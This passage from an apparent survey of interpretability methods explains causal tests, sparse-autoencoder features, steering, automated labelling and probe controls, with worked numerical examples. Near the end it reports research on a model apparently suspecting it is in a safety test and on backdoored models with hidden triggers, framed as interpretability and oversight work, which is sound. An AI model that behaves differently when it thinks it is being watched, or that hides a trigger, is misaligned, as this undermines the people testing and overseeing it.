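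A weak effect doesn't prove that a unit has no role, because other units may do the same job. If an output depends on the larger of two equal features, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the output. Freiesleben predicts that removing all 37 airplane units would also do little harm, but only the experiment could confirm this.

Barez and colleagues divide causal validity into three scores. Let *M* be the model's performance on a task. Then

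$$\text{necessity} = 1-\frac{M_{\text{without}}}{M_{\text{normal}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{alone}}}{M_{\text{normal}}}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{|\text{effect on the task}|}{\text{sum of }|\text{effects}|\text{ on all tasks}}$$

where "without" means that researchers have replaced the feature with a neutral value, and "alone" means that they have replaced everything else. Suppose a model scores 10 on spelling, and removing a feature lowers this to 2. The necessity is 0.8. If the feature alone gives a score of 3, the sufficiency is 0.3. If removing it also costs 1 point on each of two other tasks, the specificity is 8/10, or 0.8. According to the survey, a circuit (a set of connected components that researchers credit with a behaviour) is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in that behaviour.

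### Concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, was an early attempt to get from detection to use. The researcher fits a probe for a concept to an image classifier's activations at one layer and takes the probe's direction, *v*. The researcher then asks whether a tiny step along *v* would raise the classifier's score *h* for some class:

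$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x))\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of that class's images for which *S* is positive. If a small step towards "red" raises the fire-engine score for 90 of 100 photographs of fire engines, the TCAV score is 0.9. Even a meaningless direction will raise some scores, so vectors fitted to random sets of images provide a baseline.

TCAV can expose associations that a developer would want to know about. Freiesleben reports that TCAV showed that a well-known image classifier associated aprons with women and relied on gender to recognise them. But the score counts only whether each effect is positive or negative, so a concept that raises every fire-engine score slightly gets the same result as one that dominates the decision. A tiny step toward the concept also can't show what would happen if the concept were absent, and the method doesn't check whether that step changes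 other things.

### Swapping values between inputs

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies the feature's value from one run into the other. This makes larger changes while using a value that the model produced.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two before the third. The hypothesis has two variables, P for the sum of the first two numbers and Q for the third, and the answer is P + Q. The researcher has found one direction that seems to carry P and another that seems to carry Q. The network first runs on 1 + 2 + 3. The researcher then copies values into this run from a run on 4 + 5 + 6:

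| Copied from the second run | P | Q | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| P | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Q | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Both | 9 | 6 | 15 |

If the network outputs 12 when the researcher copies only the first direction, the hypothesis has passed a demanding test, because neither input has 12 as its answer and a direction that carried the final total would have produced 15. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and counts how often the prediction is right. If it is always right, the two-variable account is a causal abstraction of the network, which is a simpler causal model whose variables respond to interventions in the same way as the matching parts of the network.

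Passing this test shows that a location carries enough information to determine the sum, perhaps along with other information. It doesn't prove that the network has a category for "pairs that add up to 9", because the researcher would also get 12 by copying the first two numbers at the network's input, where the network hasn't added them yet. To show that the network groups inputs by their sum, the researcher would also need to find that 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 produce the same value at that location.

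### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL, a test that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies interchange interventions to facts. It checks whether a researcher can change one attribute that a model assigns to a city or a person without changing the others. Karvonen and colleagues, who included RAVEL in their benchmark, give the example of trying to make a model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

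The procedure encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with an SAE. It copies the values of some latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model. A cause score measures how often the chosen attribute, such as the country, changes. An isolation score measures how well the edit preserves the other attributes, and the final score is the average of the two. Both are needed because replacing the whole activation for Paris with Tokyo's would reliably change the country but would also change the language, and doing nothing would preserve every attribute, including the country.

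Karvonen and colleagues trained a rule to choose which latents to copy, using 7,000 examples, half aimed at changing attributes and half at preserving them. A good score therefore shows that some set of latents separates country from language, but not that any one latent stands for "country" or that a person browsing the dictionary would have found the right set. For comparison, a method that could also learn its own directions scored 0.87.

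It is also hard to decide what should stay fixed. The attributes for cities were country, continent and language. A model that learned that Paris was in Japan and reasoned correctly would also place it in Asia. If the isolation score requires the continent to remain Europe, it penalises a sensible inference. The rule that nothing else should change can only apply to facts that are independent of the concept, so researchers must know which facts depend on which before they can use it.

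### Ablations scored by probes

Steering may alter the model's behaviour by changing only a few important latents, even when the concept is spread over many others. Karvonen and colleagues therefore designed two further tests that try to remove the concept, which is harder because any latent the researcher misses will still carry it. Both tests set a limited number of latents to zero, usually 20.

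Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on data that contains a misleading correlation. For example, a probe might be trained to tell professors from nurses on data in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It will rely partly on gender and make mistakes on female professors and male nurses. The researcher then sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and applies the same probe again. If these latents captured gender completely and contained little else, the probe should now identify more professions correctly.

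Targeted probe perturbation works with several concepts at once. The researcher trains a probe for each concept and finds the latents most relevant to it. A high score means that removing the latents for "nurse", for example, makes the nurse probe much less accurate but barely affects the probes for other professions.

On Gemma-2-2B, at the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on both tests and on RAVEL. With most other designs, spurious correlation removal worked less well when the dictionary was larger. Scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were highest when more than 400 latents fired at a time, although researchers normally aim for 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that greater sparsity forces several concepts into each active latent, as happened with the latent for blue squares.

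Both tests intervene on the model, but they measure the effect on probes that the researchers trained, not on the model's output. A gender latent could score perfectly on both even if no later layer of the model used it. The results show how well an SAE separates information, which matters for anyone who wants to edit that information. Tests such as RAVEL address whether the model uses it.

### Features that detect one concept and change several

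In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feature that responds to only one concept also changes only that concept. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also control how often two labels, such as "science" and "positive", occurred together. They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

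The features did well as detectors. Most predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten features to reach its best accuracy. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might fail to affect its own concept but would rarely affect the others.

They took the feature that correlated best with each label and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They then measured the change in the log-odds of every label, according to probes on the model's final layer. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that a label applies divided by the probability that it doesn't.) Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its own label with its effects on the labels of other concepts:

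$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\text{change in its own label}|}{\text{sum of }|\text{changes}|\text{ in labels of other concepts}}$$

Independence compares the effects on one label instead, dividing the effect of its own feature by the total effect of the features for other concepts. These are the averages when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the SAEs' training data:

| Type of SAE | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B | Independence, Pythia-70M | Independence, Gemma-2-2B |
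|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Top-k | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Trained on differences between paired inputs | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Steering usually raised the intended label, but it shifted others too. A score of 0.29 would result, for example, if steering the "science" feature changed the log-odds of "science" by 1 and the log-odds of each of the seven voice, tense and sentiment labels by 0.5, since 1/3.5 is 0.29. The denominator is a sum, so testing more concepts would tend to lower the score, and the scores are meaningful only as comparisons within this study. But even the study's most selective feature scored 1.29, which means that the changes in other concepts added up to more than three-quarters of the change in the intended concept.

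The features didn't interfere with one another. When Mueller and colleagues steered two at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The sum accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation in every case they report. For example, if one feature raises the log-odds of "passive" by 0.5 and another raises them by 0.2, steering both raises them by about 0.7. This makes side effects predictable but doesn't remove them. It also means that researchers can't use a lack of interaction to show that two features have separate roles.

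Some of the spillover may come from associations the language model learned rather than from faults in the features. Scientific writing uses the passive more than most writing. A language model that has learned this should produce more passives when steered towards science, just as a model made to place Paris in Japan should also place it in Asia. Mueller and colleagues controlled the correlations in the data for the SAEs, but the language models had already learned from ordinary text. One could separate a useful association from a badly mixed feature by writing prompts that switch the domain from fantasy to science and measuring how far the voice shifts without steering.

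The steering was also very strong, and weaker steering might have been more selective. The sentences came from a narrow, artificial grammar with only four concepts. The final measurements came from probes, so they are a proxy for what the model would have written. These limitations do not make it safe to assume that a feature that detects a concept cleanly must also control it cleanly. The study's setting favoured that assumption, since the features had few concepts to separate and perfect labels were available for choosing the best features.

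A 2025 study by Arad and colleagues may explain the mismatch. It found that the features that best detect a concept in the input and the ones that best control it in the output are almost entirely different sets. Reading the word "coffee" and writing it are different tasks, and a feature can help with one but not the other. A researcher who chooses features for steering by what they respond to may therefore be choosing from the wrong set.

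### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can also produce exactly the expected change for the wrong reason, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. Suppose that *u* records whether a request is harmful, as before, but later layers use *w* instead. *w* is always 0 in normal use, but these layers would make the model refuse if it became positive.

A researcher looks for a single direction that controls refusal and finds φ = (1, 1)/√2, which points halfway between *u* and *w*. A harmless request has the activation (−1, 0), and a harmful one has (1, 0). Their dot products with φ are −1/√2 and 1/√2, a difference of √2. Copying the value along φ from the harmful run into the harmless one therefore adds √2 times φ:

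$$(-1,\,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,\,1) = (0,\,1)$$

Now *w* is 1 and the model refuses. The direction also detects harmful requests perfectly, so in this experiment it meets both of Freiesleben's conditions. Yet the model doesn't use it. The part of φ that carries the information has no effect. The intervention connected it to a second part, which has an effect but normally carries no information, and this opened a pathway that the model never uses by itself.

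One check is to copy both numbers instead of the value along φ. This gives (1, 0), and the model doesn't refuse. When copying a small part of an activation has an effect that copying all of it doesn't, the researcher should suspect a pathway of this kind.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov's group had defined such illusions so broadly that some intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions too. They also attributed the examples from real models to how Makelov's group had trained and evaluated its directions. The reply makes it less clear how common the problem is, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic above. It makes sense to require more of an intervention than success, for instance that it leaves activations within their normal range and keeps working on new kinds of input. Steering at five times a feature's maximum deliberately pushes activations outside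 that range.

### Comparing ways to steer

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared methods for steering a model towards a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the model's activations. Mueller and colleagues, summarising AxBench and similar tests, report that SAEs generally do worse than simple supervised methods that also work on activations. One such method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

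The AxBench results count against using SAEs to control models, but they are weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the categories a model uses. A prompt can steer a model without identifying anything inside it, and a supervised direction can steer better than an SAE feature by moving several of the model's categories together. AxBench also scored one concept at a time, so a method could score well even if it caused the kind of spillover that Mueller and colleagues measured.

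Success also varies widely between features. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One latent, from layer 18, worked as expected. It fired on mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese. The unaltered model continued "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos, while the steered model continued it with coffee. But steering with latents from early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering with those from late layers tended to have little effect. The steering strength that worked also differed between latents. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the study can't show how often steering fails, only that failures aren't hard to find.

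One of those cases shows what an intervention can add to detection. A latent in layer 29 had the description "references to coffee", but it also fired on "coffin". To test whether that was harmless noise, Ronge and colleagues suppressed the latent and gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the". The unaltered model wrote about a coffin, while the altered one used "casket" instead. So the latent affected the choice of words that begin with "coff", but not what the sentence was about. The model does seem to use this category, but the category is based on spelling rather than on a connection to coffee.

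### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to explain how much each rung of their ladder allows a researcher to claim.

If activations at a layer predict whether the model will refuse, this supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier representation could cause both the activations and the refusal.

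If an intervention on those activations raises the refusal rate, this supports the claim that changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the only mechanism for refusal, since other pathways may produce it too, or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks. Similarly, steering shows that a direction can be used to change the model's behaviour, but not whether the model uses that direction as a variable in its own computation.

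A counterfactual question is about a particular case, such as whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a prompt that it answered. Averages aren't enough to answer it. Suppose that a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts, and 60 after an intervention. The intervention could have switched 20 prompts from an answer to a refusal and left the rest the same, or it could have switched all 100, with 60 new refusals and 40 new answers. The average effect is the same, but the intervention would be useful as a safeguard only in the first case.

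Researchers on neural networks have an advantage over medical researchers because they can run the same prompt with and without a change to the model's computation. This shows the effect of one precise edit on one prompt. It is harder to say what the model would have done if it had classified a request as harmless, because researchers must first decide which other parts of the computation to hold fixed. They also can't generalize from one prompt to others without an account of how the parts interact.

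Papers often blur these levels. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half could make the evidence seem stronger than it was. Verbs such as "encodes" are a common cause, since some authors use them for a correlation and some readers take them to mean a mechanism. The comparison depended on judgements about what such verbs usually imply, so the exact share matters less than the pattern.

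### Is a category that the model uses a good one?

A category can pass a causal test without being a good guide to the world, as the wolf classifier's reliance on snow showed. Freiesleben also mentions a lending model for which buying a bird could make an applicant eligible for a loan. The number of pets affects the model's decision, and people with more pets may be more likely to repay, but getting another pet doesn't make anyone more creditworthy.

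A feature for gender is a poor basis for recognising aprons, but if an apron classifier uses one, finding it helps an auditor correct the classifier. A researcher who rejected the feature because it didn't suit the task would explain the classifier wrongly. Causal use is therefore close to essential for claims about how a model works. Whether the model's categories suit a task needs a separate test, such as showing a wolf classifier photographs of wolves on grass.

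A category can be useful even if the model doesn't use it. For example, a bank can flag suspicious messages with a probe that reads information the model doesn't use from its activations, as long as the probe classifies the messages correctly. But this is riskier than relying on information the model does use, because further training could remove or rearrange the unused information without visibly changing the model's behaviour. The bank would have to test the probe again to notice.

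## Can people describe the category correctly?

Researchers can misdescribe a category that a model uses. Ronge and colleagues examined a latent in Llama 3.1 8B that was described as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It fired on exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, as the description suggests, but also on a photographer getting the right exposure for a sunset. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote about adjusting a picture's look instead of its exposure, so the model does use this latent. A safety team that trusted the description might suppress the latent to make the model write less about hazards, and wouldn't expect this to change its advice on photography.

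### How automated interpretation works

Large SAEs have millions of latents, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers therefore use automated interpretation, which Steven Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023.

The researcher starts by running the model on a large body of text and collecting examples that activate the feature, usually the ones with the strongest activations. A language model reads these examples, with marks on the tokens where the feature fired, and writes a short description, such as "mentions of coffee". A language model then receives the description and some held-out text, meaning text that wasn't among the examples, and predicts how strongly the feature will fire on each token. The score is often the correlation between the predictions *p* and the true activations *a*:

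$$r = \frac{\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2\;\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and about 0 if they are useless. In a simpler version, the language model only has to pick out the passages that activate the feature, and the score is the share it gets right.

A feature can fire on text that its description doesn't fit, which lowers the feature's precision, or fail to fire on text that the description does fit, which lowers its recall. One feature that Ronge and colleagues tested did both. Its description was "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it mainly fired on words that followed "cup of" or "drank". It therefore fired on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself.

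### A label that looks right

Suppose a researcher has 100,000 passages, of which 250 are about coffee. A latent fires on 1,000 of the passages. The 20 strongest activations are all on passages about coffee, so the researcher labels the latent "coffee". These are the full counts:

| Activations | Passages | About coffee | Activation strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100 | 96 | 10 |
| Middling | 300 | 90 | 3 |
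| Weakest | 600 | 14 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 2.5 on average |

The label fits only 200 of the 1,000 passages, a precision of 20 per cent. But whether a test reveals this depends on which passages it uses. If a test mixes 50 of the strongest 100 passages with 50 on which the latent does not fire, a language model that predicts firing whenever a passage is about coffee will get about 48 of the first 50 right and almost certainly all of the others, scoring 98 per cent. If the first 50 are instead drawn at random from all 1,000, the same label scores about 60 per cent, where random guessing would score 50. Over the whole collection, the correlation is 0.68, which looks respectable because the strong activations dominate it.

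None of these tests is good at finding misses. The latent doesn't activate on 50 passages about coffee, but they are scattered among 99,000 passages where it doesn't activate. A random sample of 50 passages from those 99,000 would include a coffee passage only about one time in 40.

How bad the label is depends partly on its use. Passages about coffee account for about half of the latent's activity when each passage is weighted by activation strength (1,244 out of 2,500). Templeton and colleagues argue that weak activations matter less because the strongest ones have the most effect on the model. The label could therefore be tolerable for learning what the latent does at full strength, but it would be very bad for flagging every passage on which the latent fires.

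Real labels can be much worse than this one. Ronge and colleagues list a latent that fires on almost 97 per cent of all tokens but is described as "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts". Even if one token in a hundred were related to climate change, the description would fit only about one firing in a hundred.

### Testing labels by hand and by machine

Templeton and colleagues collected ratings for four easily described features. These ratings measured precision, since the rater saw only text on which a feature had fired. They also had Claude 3 Opus write descriptions of 100 random SAE latents and 100 random neurons and use them to predict held-out activations. The latents scored significantly better on average and also received higher precision ratings. This is good evidence that descriptions fit latents better than they fit neurons, but not that most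 of the descriptions are right.

The researchers had no systematic test of recall. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In every language, the bridge feature had a higher average activation than any other feature.

Templeton and colleagues found their most convincing label by testing one feature by hand. It fired on a variable name misspelled as "rihgt" in a Python program, which suggested labels such as "typos" or "errors in Python". The feature also fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not in a set of English directions. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, which left "errors in code" as the best label. Each of these tests used an example that fit one plausible label but not another, and a random sample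 of passages on which the feature doesn't fire would rarely include such examples. Strengthening the feature on a correct program also made the model predict an error message. The tests don't establish that the feature fires on every kind of error, and the researchers suspect that many other features represent different kinds.

Ronge and colleagues found that descriptions were also a poor guide to the differences between similar latents. Layer 18 had five latents whose descriptions mentioned coffee. For each one, they chose ten words or phrases that suited its description, such as "WiFi" for the latent described as "references to cafés and coffee culture". If the descriptions were accurate, each latent should have responded to its own set more strongly than the other four did. This happened for only two of the five sets, compared with an average of one if the labels were random. Three latents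 in different layers had exactly the same description, "references to coffee", but fired on different parts of a text about coffee and had different effects when steered.

They also found good labels, including one for expressions of regret and sadness that fitted both what activated the latent and what the latent did to the output. They chose their cases by hand, so the study doesn't give an error rate. They conclude that studying what a feature does when steered seems more helpful than relying on its description. That makes sense for controlling the model, but it helps less with finding out what a latent detects, because the features that detect a concept are often different from the ones that control it.

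### Several descriptions for one feature

If a feature responds to several things, no single short description will fit it. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that gives each feature five descriptions. The method takes 1,000 excerpts from across the strongest 1 per cent of a feature's activations, instead of only the very strongest. It converts the excerpts into embeddings and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. A language model then describes each cluster from the 20 excerpts in it that activate the feature most. In the coffee example, the strongest 1 per cent would cover all 1,000 passages on which the latent fires, so the method could describe the 800 that aren't about coffee.

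One neuron in GPT-2 XL was described in an earlier analysis as possibly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single concept. But PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

The method tests a description by comparing the feature's activations on generated texts that fit the description with its activations on control texts. The score is the probability that a matching text activates the feature more than a control text does. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that gives one description. But picking the best of five raises the score, and even the best of five descriptions borrowed from other neurons scored 0.65. The average over all five of a neuron's own descriptions was also 0.65, almost the same as for the single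 description. If a neuron really responded to five things, all five descriptions should score well, so many of them are probably inaccurate.

For SAE latents from Gemma Scope, PRISM's best description scored 0.54 and a competing method's single description scored 0.58, a difference well within the margin of error. One possible reason PRISM did no better is that it selects excerpts by their average activation, which may suit neurons better than latents that fire on only a word or two.

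Longer lists of descriptions also have a drawback, because a list with enough entries can describe any set of inputs, however arbitrary, just as a label can if exceptions are added to it. PRISM limits this somewhat by always using five clusters, but a feature with one meaning then gets five versions of the same description. PRISM therefore measures how similar the five descriptions are, and treats a feature as more polysemantic if they are very different.

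### Is the label wrong, or the feature?

Generated text can also help to find misses, because researchers don't have to wait for a rare concept to turn up in a sample. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used it to evaluate features that consist of groups of neurons that activate together. A language model described each feature from its strongest examples, then wrote five sentences that expressed the described concept and five neutral ones. For each sentence, Shafran and colleagues took the highest similarity between the feature and any token's activation. The score compares the averages:

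$$S = \log\frac{\bar a_{\text{concept}}}{\bar a_{\text{neutral}}}$$

More than 75 per cent of the features had positive scores, and the features generally did about as well as latents from public SAEs or better. But even a feature that averaged 0.21 on the concept sentences and 0.20 on the neutral ones would have a positive score. The neutral sentences are also unlikely to include near misses, so the latent for "coff" from the previous section would probably have a positive score with the label "coffee". The mistake would show only if a neutral sentence mentioned something like a coffin.

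A low score is hard to interpret too. If a feature described as responding to coffee doesn't activate on some sentences about coffee, the description may be wrong, or it may be right and the feature may miss some cases. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separated these possibilities in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by leaving out the description. They showed a language model 15 short excerpts that activated an SAE latent and asked it to write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

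In an SAE with about a million latents, most latents scored well. But of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 per cent) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. These results are rough because each latent had only ten texts. A latent that fires on 70 per cent of such texts overall would fire on five or fewer of the ten about 15 per cent of the time. The 23 lowest results are very unlikely to be due to chance, though, so a latent can have a high interpretation score and still miss most of its category.

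To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 texts on which a latent had failed to fire with real examples and unrelated texts. Annotators who didn't know which was which rated 79 per cent of the 62 texts "indistinguishable" from the latent's examples, compared with 83 per cent of the real examples.

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. In a separate comparison, it also fell as dictionary size increased for all seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. This fits the finding that absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, since absorption is one way for a latent to miss cases. The test covers only fairly common latents that still fire when the researchers cut the surrounding text to about 20 tokens. These requirements excluded 79 per cent of latents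 in the largest SAEs, so the results may not apply to rare latents or to those that depend on a long context.

The annotators' ratings don't rule out that a latent follows a distinction people don't notice. Templeton and colleagues point out that many features may represent something more specific than researchers can see in the examples. A latent that activates on only half of the texts that look alike to people therefore isn't necessarily missing part of its category. Counting the other half as errors assumes that the right category is the one a person would pick.

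### Must good categories be human ones?

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, a paper on explainable AI (XAI), Freiesleben and König (2023) argue against assuming that networks learn human concepts. People share concepts partly because they need to communicate, and they use the same concepts for many different tasks. Training usually doesn't put these pressures on a network, and a classifier can often use a shortcut, such as recognizing a wolf by the snow behind it. Some training methods also discourage a network from giving each concept its own neuron. Dropout, for example, switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't depend too much on any one of them. Freiesleben and König also point out that removing single neurons from image classifiers has weak effects.

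Some of these arguments are weaker for language models. A language model has never needed to communicate, but the people whose writing it predicts did, so tracking their concepts should help it predict their words. The argument from dropout is about single neurons, and a network could still represent a concept as a direction across many neurons. But the categories may still not match human ones exactly, and the latent for "coff", which comes from a language model, is one that doesn't.

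Interpretability research needs a weaker assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new data. It requires only that people could learn the network's concepts, not that they already have them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and argue that explaining networks is intractable without it. Their argument gives a reason to hope that the principle is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

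It therefore helps if a category resembles a human one, but this is a poor condition for accepting it. A familiar category is easier to describe, and more people can check the description. But Freiesleben and König warn that researchers who prefer intuitive explanations will fit them to people's expectations instead of to the model. If researchers discarded every latent without an obvious label, the remaining latents would make the model look more human than it is.

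### Teaching people a model's concepts

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for new chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers kept concepts that were novel and that they could teach to another AI system that hadn't already learned them. They then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions, by having them study prototype positions for each one. In one of these positions, most players would keep attacking on the king's side of the board, but AlphaZero wouldn't.

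After studying AlphaZero's moves, the four grandmasters were better at finding the moves it would choose in positions involving the concepts. The concepts probably weren't entirely alien to them, because many combined familiar chess ideas, though in ways that break with traditional principles. Four players are too few to estimate how well such teaching works, and some of the improvement could have come from practice or from a better general sense of AlphaZero's style. A comparison with players who studied other AlphaZero moves would help to rule this out. Because the researchers selected concepts that another AI system could learn, the result is little evidence about concepts that are hard to teach.

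The grandmasters learned from examples rather than from a verbal definition. If they can apply a concept correctly to new positions, it seems wrong to call the category useless just because nobody has named it. A category should therefore meet the standard of description if people can learn to classify new cases correctly, with or without words. A short label is one way to achieve this, and other people can use it without studying the examples.

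*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for concepts that have none. It argues that people and machines have different concepts, so understanding AI is partly a problem of communication. New words could teach human concepts to a model or let people refer to the model's own. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many contexts but specific enough to carry precise information. The paper demonstrates one new word that controls the length of a model's responses and another that makes its responses more varied. These show that a new word can be a good way to control a model. But people already understood length and variety, so the demonstrations don't show that a new word can help anyone understand a concept that only the machine had.

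### Describing activations directly

Natural-language autoencoders use ordinary language but give up the fixed list of categories. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic. Like an SAE, the system compresses an activation and then tries to reconstruct it, but the compressed version is a passage of text. One language model, the verbalizer *V*, turns the activation into a description. Another, the reconstructor *R*, turns the description back into an activation without seeing the original. Training minimises

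$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - R(V(a)) \rVert^2$$

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer produces nonsense without further training, so the researchers first train both models on another language model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, with a penalty that helps keep them readable. Explained variance rises from about 0.3 to 0.4 at the start to 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions still leave out a fair amount.

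In automated interpretation, a label for an SAE latent is a claim about every input on which the latent fires. A natural-language autoencoder describes a single activation, so its description doesn't show which other inputs the model treats the same way. If two descriptions both mention Russian, a researcher still has to test whether the model has one category for Russian or several.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is true. The two models could develop a private code that uses the choice and order of words to carry information human readers can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the descriptions.

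The researchers also tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew some of what an activation should contain. Results improved with training, though sometimes only a little. On a classification task, the score of the version for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

The descriptions still contain many false claims about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. Training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

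Claims about the model's own state are harder to check, because there is no text to compare them with. One approach is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

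That result could simply mean that the edit made the word "mouse" more likely. In a better test, the prompt asked for an odd number but offered a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect. The edit didn't supply the answer, so the description had probably captured something about how the model represented the reward. But the original behaviour depended heavily on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

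Researchers can also change the situation and predict how the descriptions should change. Some descriptions suggested that the model suspected a safety test even though it hadn't written this. Nobody can observe such a suspicion directly, but it should be more common in tests than in ordinary use. In 10 of 16 evaluations, these descriptions appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. They appeared in only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing evaluations. They also became less common, or no more common, when the researchers rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic. These results support using the descriptions to compare conditions, but not to estimate how often the model suspects a test.

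Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it could infer and describe things that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this. The verbalizer could also fail to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. Such a model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it, but the researchers don't know how common this is. A probe or an SAE might find the trigger's category inside the model, but someone would still have to work out from examples what activates it.

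## Can the tests tell a good category from a random one?

A verbalizer can produce a fluent description of something that isn't in the activation. Probes, SAEs and automated interpretation similarly return an answer whether or not there is a category to find. A score of 0.9 therefore means little until we know what score the same test gives something that can't be a good category, such as a random direction. The 0.9 is impressive if the random direction scores 0.5, but not if it scores 0.87.

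This kind of comparison, called a control, can change how strong a result looks. For example, PRISM's best descriptions of neurons scored 0.35 above chance but only 0.20 above descriptions taken from other neurons.

### Control tasks for probes

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for probes in 2019. Researchers were training probes to predict parts of speech from language models' activations. A powerful probe could do this by identifying each word from the activations and memorising its part of speech, such as "noun" for "dog". High accuracy therefore did not necessarily mean that the model represented grammar, though many researchers took it as a sign that it did.

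In a control task, every word gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might get label 7 and "run" label 3. The model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a linear probe and a small neural network both label 97 per cent of words correctly, but on the control task the linear probe gets 70 per cent and the network gets 93. Their selectivities are 27 and 4 points, so the network's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model than the linear probe's.

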